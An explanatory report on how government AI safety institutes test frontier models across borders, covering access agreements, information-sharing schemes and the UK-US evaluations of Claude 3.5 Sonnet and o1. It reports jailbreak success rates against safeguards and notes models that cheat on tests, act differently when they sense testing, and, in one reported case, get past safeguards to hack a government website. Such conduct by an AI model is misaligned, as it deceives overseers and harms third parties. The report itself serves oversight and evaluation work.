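# Cross-border testing of frontier AI models by government safety institutes

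## What is a government safety institute, and why would it test a model built abroad?

A government safety institute is a public or publicly backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and about a dozen governments now have one, under various names. The institutes concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. American and Chinese companies build most of these models, so an institute in London, Tokyo or Nairobi that wants to test one has to look abroad. The developer can usually refuse, and its home government may also have a view on the request.

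### Weights, interfaces and safeguards

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own computers and alter it by training it further. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights private and let the public use the model only through an app or an API, an online interface that lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. The developer of such a closed model can monitor how people use it, ban customers or withdraw it, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do once someone has downloaded the weights.

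An institute doesn't need permission to test a model it can download. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has run cyber tests on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two open-weight models from China. If a model is closed and not yet public, testers have only what the developer chooses to give them.

Most developers also add safeguards, measures meant to stop a model from helping people cause harm. They train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts for misuse. The filters and monitoring are separate from the model's weights, so a developer can switch them off for a particular tester, and anyone running a downloaded model can leave them out.

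### One evaluation from start to finish

An evaluation is a structured test of a concern about a model, such as the fear that it could let an unskilled attacker break into a hospital's computers. Ten institutes share their methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, launched in November 2024. The network's guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), describes the usual order of work for tests that a computer can grade.

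The testers first define what they are measuring. "Cyber risk" is too vague to score, but they can test whether a model finds and exploits a known type of flaw in a web server without human help. The Network wants testers to write down that definition and the reason for testing before anyone runs the model, because both limit what anyone can later claim from the result.

The institute then chooses tasks, either writing its own or borrowing published ones. The difficulty has to suit the models being tested, because if every leading model scores 95 percent, or every one scores zero, the test can't distinguish between them. A model's training data may have included published questions and their answers. Testers reduce that risk by keeping questions or answers private. They also need a point of comparison for the scores, such as human specialists' results on the same tasks.

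Then the testers try to get the model to show its full ability, a step called elicitation. A model that fails a task under its default settings may succeed once someone rewords the instructions or lets it reason for longer. This trial and error is slow and expensive, and testers who do too little of it will tend to underrate the model. UK AISI gave that warning about cyber tests in July 2026, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Testers can also overrate the model by adjusting their instructions on the same questions until they work for little else. The Network therefore recommends dividing the tasks: a handful for early experiments, 70 to 80 percent for tuning, and 20 to 30 percent that nobody looks at until the final run.

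A program can check whether the model got hold of a planted file, but scoring free-text answers takes more judgement. A second AI model often marks them against a written scheme, and people re-mark a sample to see whether they agree with its marks. The score also depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that solves a task one time in ten will score 10 percent on average with a single try, but with ten independent tries its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. The lower figure describes typical use, and the higher one is closer to what a patient attacker would get. The number of tasks affects how precise the score is. With 30 successes on 100 tasks, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

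Testers read the transcripts before they report results. Models sometimes cheat, for instance by looking up the answers online or using a solution file left in the test environment, and sometimes they behave differently because something in the prompt suggests they are being tested. A low score can also come from a badly configured copy of the model, so the Network advises comparing the results with those the developer published. A good report gives the score with its uncertainty, the model version, the settings, and whether the safeguards were on.

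Some dangers are not suited to automatically graded tests. To learn whether a model helps novices with a biological procedure, researchers run an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as web search. NIST, the American standards agency, is taking comments on a draft guide to uplift studies until February 2027.

### Why testers want early access, with the safeguards off

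A test score doesn't distinguish between a model that refuses a task and one that can't do it. If a model declines to write an attack program, testers learn that its safeguards worked on that request, but not whether it could have written the program. Its ability still matters because users find wordings that get around safeguards, and a thief who stole the weights could train the refusals away. So testers want both the ordinary version, to measure how well the safeguards hold, and a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, to measure the ability. Developers often agree to supply such versions, at least when their own government asks. CAISI, the American institute, announced in May 2026 that developers "frequently" did so, and that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

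The case for testing a model before release is that the developer can still retrain it, add a filter or hold it back. Developers cannot recall an open-weight model once they have released it. There is usually something to fix. The British AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* that UK AISI's testing had found a large number of vulnerabilities in AI models. Even pre-release testing may now come rather late. UK AISI argued in October, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), that risks are emerging earlier, while developers are still building their models.

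### The institutes and their powers

The British institute opened at the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. In *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research*, the ministerial statement that announced a memorandum with the Americans, Donelan (2024) called it the first state-backed organisation of its kind. The government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in early 2025. The institute is part of the science department and has over 100 technical staff. Mint's *AI oversight* puts its budget at about £66 million a year, and in October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

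The American institute has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and its parent agency, NIST (2025), announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2026 a presidential order required agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (TechRadar, *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*), and CAISI officially became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

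NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page describes CAISI's mandate. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and assesses the systems of "adversaries" as well as American ones. It must also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which conflicts a little with helping foreign institutes to test American models. CAISI is small for such a broad mandate. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* in November 2026 that it gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, and has no permanent director. It has also stopped publishing reports on how safely particular systems perform, though it still issues guides.

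*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) grouped these two with Japan's institute, founded in February 2024. All three were technical government bodies responsible for the safety of advanced models, with no regulatory powers. Japan's institute planned to draw on other institutes' evaluations and do no research and development of its own. The EU AI Office, which also dates from early 2024, is by contrast a regulator under the EU's AI Act, with a safety unit inside it.

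Singapore and South Korea followed, presenting their institutes around the Seoul summit of May 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?*. Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre. Canada announced an institute within its innovation ministry in November 2024, according to the OECD's entry on the *Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI Canada)* (2026). It shares an abbreviation with the US centre by coincidence. Australia has a newer and much smaller institute. France and Kenya are the remaining two of the Network's ten members. India and China have their own bodies outside the Network.

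Of the bodies that Araujo and colleagues compared, only the EU AI Office had legal powers over developers. The British, American, Japanese, Singaporean, Canadian and French ones could only ask for access. The two largest still rely on cooperation. CAISI works by voluntary agreement, and the AI Security Institute wrote in October 2026 that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. Araujo and colleagues thought that being part of government probably still helped the institutes, because a company that refuses access may later face stricter measures. That threat must carry less weight when the company is based in another country.

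Money and skill may also help an institute get access to models. The Australian MP Chaney (2026), in *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, compared her country's A$30 million over four years with British funding 16 times as large, and credited the British funding with winning early access to Mythos. Anthropic had withheld the model from the public in April 2026 for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws. But in September Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that UK AISI would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to give the institute access.

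### The case for testing across borders, and the case against

A country without a frontier developer still has hospitals, banks and power stations that a misused or malfunctioning model could damage. In 2026 an OpenAI model got past its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website, AFP reported. That October, governments and companies in many countries shut down websites after AI models uncovered critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. If Australians or Britons could suffer such harms, their governments have a clear interest in knowing beforehand what the models can do, and the developer's own government has no particular duty to find out for them.

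Expertise is also scarce, and the best-equipped public tester of an American model may well be a foreign one. The United States hosts many of the leading companies but spends a fraction of what Britain spends on its institute. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive access to Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing. It released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely, according to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

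A second tester can catch the first one's mistakes. Scores depend so much on elicitation that two competent teams can reach different results for the same model, which a single test would not reveal. Another reason is political independence. Former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report to it informally, and critics worry that the centre's findings could be altered or muted to suit the industry. A foreign institute does not answer to the White House, but its independence is also limited because it depends on the same companies' goodwill for access to their next models.

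One objection to testing foreign models is that institutes duplicate each other's work. Araujo and colleagues noticed in 2024 that the institutes were mostly running general evaluations that were not specific to their own countries, and expected diminishing returns as more institutes joined. They suggested that institutes specialise, but granted that some redundancy gives an extra line of defence. The objection seems much stronger against a ninth institute repeating the same cyber test than against a second.

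Developers are likely to object most to the delay. Each new tester needs technical support and time with the model while competitors are preparing to release theirs. Araujo and colleagues pointed out that companies may find the extra scrutiny burdensome and stop cooperating. Shortening each test is a poor remedy because a hurried evaluation will probably understate what the model can do.

When institutes in several countries share commercially sensitive and potentially dangerous information, it can leak from more places, which Araujo and colleagues described as a larger "vulnerability surface". The risk is most serious for the version of a model without safeguards, which testers most want and which would do the most harm if it leaked. To limit duplicated work, they suggested a network with tiers of membership, in which core members would see most of the information and accept limits on their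 reach in return, while outer members would see less. Such tiers should also reduce the number of places where a leak could start, but outer countries would have to trust the core members' results.

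## How can institutes in different countries arrange to test the same model?

Two institutes that want to test the same unreleased model can each run their own tests and exchange results, or they can pool their staff in one team. The foreign institute can also send its tests for the home institute to run, or accept the home institute's findings without running any tests. More people have to agree to an arrangement that gives the foreign institute more direct access to the model.

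### Dividing up the work

With separate tests, each institute gets its own access from the developer, chooses its own tasks and keeps its own transcripts. The British and American institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet this way in autumn 2024. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) described parallel tests whose results the institutes then shared, though the institutes called the test joint. Two teams that write their own instructions are less likely to make the same mistake, so this is the most independent arrangement. It is also the most work for the developer, which has to support two sets of testers just before a release. The foreign institute needs the developer's agreement and, in practice, a home government that doesn't object.

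An institute with separate access to a model may not have good access. UK AISI tested a near-final version of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and shared its results with the American institute, according to Anthropic's summary of the model, quoted in the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The post guessed that the British testers had only shallow access, because Anthropic had described its techniques for getting answers without refusals as internal and would probably have advertised any use of them by outsiders. Exchanging results is less useful when one institute has a weaker version to test. If the guess is right, UK AISI could have missed abilities that users with more time would later find.

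A mixed team needs the developer to set up access only once, and everyone on it can read the same transcripts. That should save the developer time, and the foreign staff can watch how the home institute arrives at a score. But if the team makes a bad assumption, both countries get the same wrong answer. The team also needs staff who can work in each other's offices. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to exchange staff as well as model access, according to UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) announced a similar arrangement for lending staff to and from Canada, and plans for an office in San Francisco.

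Nationality rules could suddenly break up a team of testers from different countries. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, as the British defence think tank RUSI noted in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. A British tester on loan to an American institute would presumably have lost access too.

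The home institute can run the foreign institute's tests, which means sending the tests abroad instead of the model. Shared software makes this practical. UK AISI released its testing platform, Inspect, to the public in 2024, so a test written for it in London should run on another institute's computers with little change. The home institute has to agree to do the work, and the developer has to agree to let the results go abroad. The foreign institute must hand over its private tasks, and perhaps its techniques for getting dangerous answers out of a model. It also relies on the home institute to elicit the model's full capabilities, and people running someone else's task may not notice when the model fails only because a tool is missing.

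Accepting the other institute's findings, as Japan's institute planned to do, takes almost no time. The foreign institute can ask for the settings and some transcripts, and repeat a few tests once the model is public, but it can't independently check the findings before release. How acceptable this is will depend on how much it trusts the home institute. The Associated Press report that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to the White House has probably made it harder for other governments to rely on CAISI alone.

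| Arrangement | Who handles the model | Who sees the raw transcripts | Who must agree | Time | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tests, then an exchange | Both institutes | Each sees its own, and more if the other agrees | The developer, for each institute; in practice the home government | Most for the developer; the institutes can work at the same time | High |
| One mixed team | Staff of both, on one system | The whole team | The developer, both institutes and the home government | Slow to set up, then quick | Medium: the team can share a mistake |
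| Home institute runs foreign tests | Home institute only | Home institute; the foreign one sees what it is given | Home institute; the developer, for sending results abroad | Extra work for the home institute, slow corrections | Medium: own questions, someone else's hands |
| Foreign institute accepts findings | Home institute only | Home institute, unless it passes them on | Whoever controls the report, usually with the developer's consent | Almost none | Low |

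Most of these permissions are unnecessary for an open-weight model. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had published. NIST reported that their experts met weekly to coordinate. The institutes ran the same three published sets of questions, and accepted that some questions were probably too easy to reveal differences between leading models. They wanted to practise testing together, and an open-weight model let them do that without negotiating access or protecting a developer's secrets.

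### The agreements behind the access

The institutes rely on voluntary agreements to test closed, unreleased models. The American institute signed its first two in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models from both companies before and after release, and would work with them on measuring and reducing risks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding, so the institute had a promise of access but no obvious way to enforce it.

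In the 2024 announcement, the American institute said it planned to give the companies feedback on safety improvements "in close collaboration" with UK AISI. Collaborating on feedback would be difficult without discussing the test results, so the agreements presumably allowed some exchange with the British. But NIST published only a summary, so it is unclear how much the institutes could share with each other and whether a company could veto it.

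CAISI announced further agreements in May 2026, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They cover research, as well as testing before and after release. They also allow tests in classified settings, and experts from other American agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, so findings can be shared fairly widely within the US government. The announcement names no foreign partner. One stated aim is to help the government understand international AI competition, which fits poorly with sending the results abroad.

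CAISI had also renegotiated the older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Neither announcement makes clear whether Britain still has the role it had in the 2024 agreements.

Britain's arrangements began with a political promise at the 2023 Bletchley summit, where 11 countries and the leading developers, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to cooperate on safety testing. The British government has since published its agreements with several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so outsiders know more about the British terms than the American ones. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), from the British science department (DSIT), is loosely worded. The partners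 "may" expand OpenAI's existing work with UK AISI and develop a new programme for sharing technical information, but the memorandum does not commit OpenAI to providing any particular model, or to any delivery date.

The December 2025 agreement with Google is firmer. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) promises UK AISI "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models and lasts 36 months. Google DeepMind (2025) said the new research partnership goes beyond testing to include joint publications and shared access to its models, data and ideas. Google DeepMind's head signed the memorandum, but the legal party is Google LLC of Mountain View, California, so UK AISI is dealing with an American company even for the laboratory most closely associated with London.

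The OpenAI and Google memoranda are both voluntary and not legally binding, and neither mentions passing results to another government. The only data rules in the Google memorandum concern privacy law. UK AISI is therefore formally free to share a good deal, unless other agreements forbid it. In practice it would have to ask the developer first, because an institute that sent results abroad without warning might not get the developer's next model.

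A developer can have both institutes test its models by signing a separate agreement with each. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announced two such agreements in May 2026. The company would work with CAISI to develop methods for provoking failures and misuse, including shared datasets and workflows. It would work with UK AISI to study dangerous capabilities, the safeguards against them, and how chatbots affect people in sensitive conversations. Microsoft endorsed common methods through the Network but did not describe a way for one institute's results to reach the other.

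These arrangements also don't bind the developer's home government. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until American officials had tested them. Officials wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic had already launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving the institute early access, though the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release only the week before, a government spokesperson told IT Pro (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

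The administration dropped its request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), and UK AISI was soon testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The British AI minister was confident about access to this generation of models but less confident about future access. He said in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

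### What should an institute share?

An institute with access still has to decide what to tell the others. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposed a way to decide this for the British and American institutes, which she considered best placed to get information from developers. Sharing has some advantages for them. If institutes agree on methods, a developer faces fewer conflicting demands and has less reason to move to where standards are weakest. Other institutes can take on some of the work, and are more likely to trust the two that hold most of the information.

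Under her scheme, an institute with information that would be useful to share asks whether it includes sensitive or proprietary material, and whether a leak could advance research into more capable AI or increase risks to national security. If both answers are no, the institute should share the information with the Network by default. If either answer is yes, it should not share the information with the Network for now, though it might still give it to a trusted ally. If at least one answer is unclear and neither is yes, the institute decides case by case.

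| Thurnherr's tier | What she puts in it |
|---|---|
| "No brainers": share by default | Lessons about running an institute; standards for evaluation and risk management; testing software; definitions of an AI incident |
| "Gray area": decide case by case | Early research results; forecasts of risks and capabilities; detailed test methods; results from tests after release; results from pre-release tests, if shared after release |
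| "High trust": withhold from the Network, perhaps share with an ally | Results from pre-release tests, if shared before release; access to unreleased models; weights, private datasets and other trade secrets; reports of cyber incidents at developers |

The same test result can belong to different tiers before and after the model's release. Before release, a competitor or hostile government could use it to learn what the developer is about to sell and which research directions have succeeded. After release, anyone can test the model, so much of this information is no longer secret. Thurnherr still puts the result in the gray area, because a detailed report could embarrass the developer or show people how to misuse the model.

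Access to the unreleased model carries the same dangers, and a leak could also damage the home institute's work. If the law doesn't require developers to cooperate, they can respond to a leak by withholding information, and the institute may not know what information to request.

Early results lose much of their value by release day, and under Thurnherr's default, most members of the Network would get them too late to warn hospitals or banks before attackers have the model. Her exception for trusted allies helps one or two countries but does little for the rest. A short warning without technical details might be a reasonable compromise. She herself recommends splitting the categories more finely, because the sensitivity of a result depends on its subject and how detailed it is.

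The institutes have shared low-risk material at least as openly as she suggested. UK AISI released Inspect to everyone, not just the Network, and in June 2026 it published an "engineering playbook" containing more of the software behind its tests. The Network published advice on testing that July. The institutes have also published some gray-area material. The British and American institutes released their results for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet four weeks after the model came out, and their technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) included the instructions for the AI model that graded Claude's safeguards. CAISI has since stopped publishing its reports on particular systems, while UK AISI continues to publish its own.

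The most sensitive exchanges also fit the scheme fairly well. The known cases of institutes sharing unreleased models or pre-release results are between Britain and the United States, the kind of bilateral arrangement Thurnherr allowed for. Britain's agreement with Australia, signed in May 2026, is more modest. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists information about risks, good testing practice and joint research, but does not mention unreleased models or their test results.

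Thurnherr's scheme fits the events of September 2026 less well. She treats the decision to share as one for the institutes, guided by national priorities, whereas the White House went straight to the developers. She also groups Britain with the United States as countries that have frontier developers and information to share, but for American models, at least, Britain was the one receiving information. Thurnherr expected some change of this kind, and warned that the two institutes might lose their advantage and that the scheme would need frequent revision. A version for 2026 would probably need a third question, about whether the home government would let the information leave the country.

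### An invented example: three weeks to release

In a hypothetical example, a developer in country A plans to release a closed model in three weeks, and the institutes of A and B both want to know whether it can carry out cyberattacks. Day 1 is a Monday and the release is on Monday, day 22, which leaves 15 working days. A full test takes ten working days, with two for setup, five for elicitation and three for the final run. The numbers are made up, but the time pressure is realistic. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that the institutes had only a "limited period" of access.

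In both versions below, A's institute starts its own test on day 1, finishes setting up on day 2, finishes elicitation on day 9 and completes its final run on day 12. The table shows B's side of the work.

| Day | Separate tests, then an exchange | A's institute runs B's tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B's institute asks the developer for access. The developer consults A's government. | B's institute asks A's institute to run its tests. The developer agrees that B can see the results. |
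| 2 | B's institute and the developer settle the security terms. | B's staff choose from their 60 private tasks, and hold back the 15 they least want to reveal. |
| 3 | B waits for A's government and prepares its tasks. | B sends 45 tasks. A's staff check the code. |
| 4 | B is still waiting. | A's staff try five tasks. Two fail because a program is missing. |
| 5 | A's government approves. | B sends a corrected version. |
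| 8 | B's institute gets access and starts setting up. | A's staff run the first round of elicitation and report back to B. |
| 9 | B finishes setting up. | B changes its instructions; A runs a second round. |
| 10 | B starts elicitation. | Third round. |
| 11 | B continues. | Fourth round. |
| 12 | B stops elicitation, two days short of a full test. | Fifth and last round. |
| 15 | B squeezes its final run into one day. | A's staff start the final run of B's tasks. |
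| 16 | The institutes exchange written results at the same hour. | The final run ends. The developer checks the transcripts for trade secrets. |
| 17 | They find that B's score is higher because it let each attempt run longer. | B receives the scores and edited transcripts. |
| 18 | The developer tightens a filter. | B asks about three odd failures, and A's staff repeat those tasks. |
| 19 | Both institutes retest the filter. | The developer tightens a filter. A's staff retest it and send B the result. |
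| 22 | Release. | Release. |

With separate tests, B's institute has the model for six working days before the exchange, while A's institute has ten for the same stages. B's institute gets three days of elicitation instead of five, so it is more likely to underrate the model, but its staff can still try several ideas in a day and read every transcript. The simultaneous exchange on day 16 also matters, because an institute that saw the other's score first might be tempted to keep adjusting its own test until the scores agreed.

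When A's institute runs B's tests, B gets five rounds of elicitation, one a day, because it has to send each change across the border and wait for A's staff. Those staff are also running their own test, so A's institute needs spare people as well as goodwill. B gives up a quarter of its tasks and sees its first full results a day later than it would with separate tests. Two days remain to fix any problems the tests find, which is enough time to add a filter but not to retrain the model.

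The better arrangement for B depends a lot on A's government. If the approval that came on day 5 takes another week, B's institute gets the model on day 15, with five working days left. The same happens if A's government insists on finishing its own tests first, as the White House did in September. After two days of setup, B would have three days for everything else, including any repairs. Sending tests to A's institute avoids most of that delay, provided A's government agrees to count them as part of its own review and lets the institute share the results before the model is released.

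B's institute would still have to trust A's staff to run its tests. It could check their work by asking them to run the same tasks on an open-weight model that it can also test itself. If the two sets of scores disagree, something is wrong with the set-up in A, and B's institute can find that out in the first week. If they agree, B's institute knows that A's staff can run its tasks properly, but not that they have reported everything they saw in the new model.

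## What did the American and British institutes agree, and what have they tested together?

On 1 April 2024, Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding on how their countries' institutes would cooperate. About six months later, the institutes tested an unreleased model together for the first time. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) "summarises key elements" of the memorandum, but the full text is not public and may contain further promises or conditions.

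### The memorandum, point by point

The institutes planned to develop a shared approach to evaluation, covering methods, infrastructure and processes. This would require them to agree how to design and score tasks, run them on compatible software, and work in a similar order. Sarah Cameron, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, expected consistent testing to help businesses, but thought businesses also needed common standards for non-frontier AI models.

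The institutes also planned at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. This is a modest commitment, since testing a public model requires no special access. The note doesn't mention joint tests of unreleased models, which are harder to arrange and more useful.

The institutes planned joint technical research to improve scientific knowledge of frontier models and help the two countries align their policies. They promised only to "explore" staff exchanges, which did not commit them to any. They planned to share information "across the breadth of their activities", but only as far as national laws, regulations and contracts allowed. Both governments also said they would seek similar partnerships with other countries and work with them on international standards for safety testing.

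Officials described the deal more boldly in their announcements. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* said the partnership would take effect immediately and let the institutes work "seamlessly" together. UK AISI announced that the institutes would share access to models and allow staff transfers. The published note does not mention model access, and the public record does not show whether the full memorandum goes further than the note or UK AISI's announcement overstated the deal.

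### What "intend to" and "contracts" mean

Nearly every promise in the note begins with "intend to". Governments often use this phrase in memoranda, where a treaty would use "shall", to record a plan without creating a legal duty. The note does not state whether it is legally binding, but the same two governments used the phrase throughout a broader technology memorandum in September 2025. That memorandum, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, states that it creates no legally binding obligations, commits neither side to spend money, and allows either side to withdraw by written notice.

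If the 2024 memorandum works the same way, each side has committed to making an honest attempt. A government that stopped sharing test results would annoy its partner and might lose access to the partner's results, but the partner could not take it to court.

The reference to contracts gives developers a say in what the institutes share, even though they did not sign the memorandum. Suppose a developer offers UK AISI early access to a model on condition that the results stay within the British government. If UK AISI accepts, it can't send the results to the American institute without breaking its contract, and the memorandum does not require it to. The developer could instead set a milder condition, such as allowing the institutes to exchange scores but not transcripts, or making them wait until release day. It can set new conditions each time it offers a model, so what the institutes can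 share may change from one test to the next without either government changing its policy.

This seriously limits the promise to share, but a memorandum that overrode contracts would probably have made developers less willing to give access. The British memoranda with OpenAI and Google are not legally binding, so any enforceable limits on sharing are presumably in separate confidentiality terms. That would make it hard for outsiders to know how much the clause restricts.

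### The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The institutes went beyond their published promise within the year by testing two unreleased models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (released on 22 October 2024) and OpenAI's o1 (released on 5 December). Both tests covered biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, and the Claude test also covered safeguards. Each time, the institutes gave the developer their early findings before release and published their results afterwards.

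Each institute ran its own tests in each domain. The American institute relied on published sets of tasks, which outsiders can repeat, while the British one used more private tasks. In the cyber tests, both used "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. The American institute took 40 from professional-level competitions. The British institute used 47, of which 32 were private, and had experts grade the challenges by the skill required, using levels such as "technical non-expert", who might be a software engineer with little knowledge of security, and "apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience in the field.

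The two institutes also tested software skills differently. The Americans asked the models to improve small machine-learning systems, for example one that identifies sea creatures in photographs. The British tasks included repairing faulty servers, debugging code and answering questions that required research. The main scores were as follows, in percent:

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
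|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: cyber challenges solved at least once in ten tries | 32.5 | 35 | 45 | 35 |
| UK: non-expert cyber tasks, same measure | 90 | 82 | 79 | 90 |
| UK: apprentice cyber tasks, same measure | 36 | 29 | 36 | 46 |
| US: improving machine-learning systems (0 = no improvement, 100 = best human result) | 57 | 48 | 48 | 49 |
| UK: software engineering | 66 | 64 | 50 | 67 |
| UK: general reasoning | 47 | 35 | 57 | 58 |

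Some of these gaps are tiny. On the American cyber challenges, Claude solved 13 tasks and the best comparison model solved 14. Claude's lead on the British apprentice tasks also came down to a single task, five out of 14 against four. The scores could move between reports as well. In the o1 report, the same Claude model has 46 percent on apprentice tasks instead of 36, which fits one more success in a set that had shrunk to 13 tasks. (One summary line in the o1 report gives o1 46 percent too, but the detailed results and the official overview both give 36.)

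o1's result on the American cyber challenges was more interesting. It solved 18 tasks, including all 14 that Claude solved, and three of the 18 were cryptography problems that no other model had managed. That is still modest evidence that o1 was the better hacker. If the two models were equally able, the four tasks that separated them would all go to the same model about one time in eight. The British tests pointed the other way, with Claude ahead at both levels of difficulty, though mostly within the margin of error. The institutes concluded that o1 was largely on a par with earlier models except in cryptography. A government with only the American score might have been more alarmed, so in this case the second set of tests was useful.

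The British testers also looked into why Claude failed. On one apprentice task, they gave it the correct strategy and part of the code, and it still couldn't write a working attack. This suggests that the model would have given little help on that task to a person who already had the right idea. A failed automated test alone would not have shown this.

Only the American institute published its biology results. Claude did much worse than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory protocols and reading scientific figures, but slightly better than them at questions about DNA and protein sequences when it had specialist software. o1 performed about as well as the comparison models, and the software helped it too. UK AISI may have had good security reasons for withholding its findings on both models, but outsiders can't tell whether the two institutes agreed on biology, where a mistake could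 be most dangerous.

The safeguard results for Claude were much clearer. Both institutes tried jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. UK AISI reused, unchanged, an attack it had prepared against the older version of Claude. On a published set of harmful requests, the upgraded Claude complied with 78 percent on a single try and with 98 percent at least once in five tries (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). On tasks that involved using software tools, a simple template raised compliance from 13 percent to 84 percent. US AISI found that variants of public jailbreaks worked on most harmful requests in every category it tested.

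Anthropic released the model despite the results. The tests gave the company information, but neither government had a decision to make about the release. The institutes did not publicly advise against it, and they warned readers not to treat the results as a judgement on whether the model was safe to release. They had tested only the refusals built into the model, so account monitoring and bans might still have stopped some attackers.

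### Limits on access and time

The institutes did not publish how many days they had with either model. The scores may understate what the models could do, because the institutes expected users with more time to find better techniques and spent much less on each task than a human expert would cost. The testers also tuned their set-up specifically for Claude, so other models might have done better in the comparisons with a set-up made for them.

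The early version of o1 that the institutes tested often failed to call its tools or format its answers properly, according to the o1 report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024). The testers rewrote their instructions to the model, added ways for it to recover from errors, and ran the full set of tests again. Even so, UK AISI wrote that it could not assess the upper limit of o1's abilities. This version also lacked some of the safeguards that OpenAI planned for the public one, which is probably why the institutes did not test o1's safeguards.

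Both institutes used the same basic method, in which the model receives a task and some tools, proposes an action, sees the result and tries again. The Americans ran their cyber and machine-learning tests on Inspect, the British software, and staff from both sides discussed methods and how to interpret the findings. But each institute was responsible for its own tests and could draw on its own government's specialists. The National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped the Americans with the cyber tests of o1, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. For Claude, the British had consulted the Home Office on a set of requests for help with crime.

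### The 2025 work on safeguards

In 2025 the institutes spent several months attacking OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards while the companies repaired them. Most of the published details come from the companies, and both institutes referred readers to the companies' accounts. The published material has no tables of scores like those from 2024, but it has much more information about what the companies fixed.

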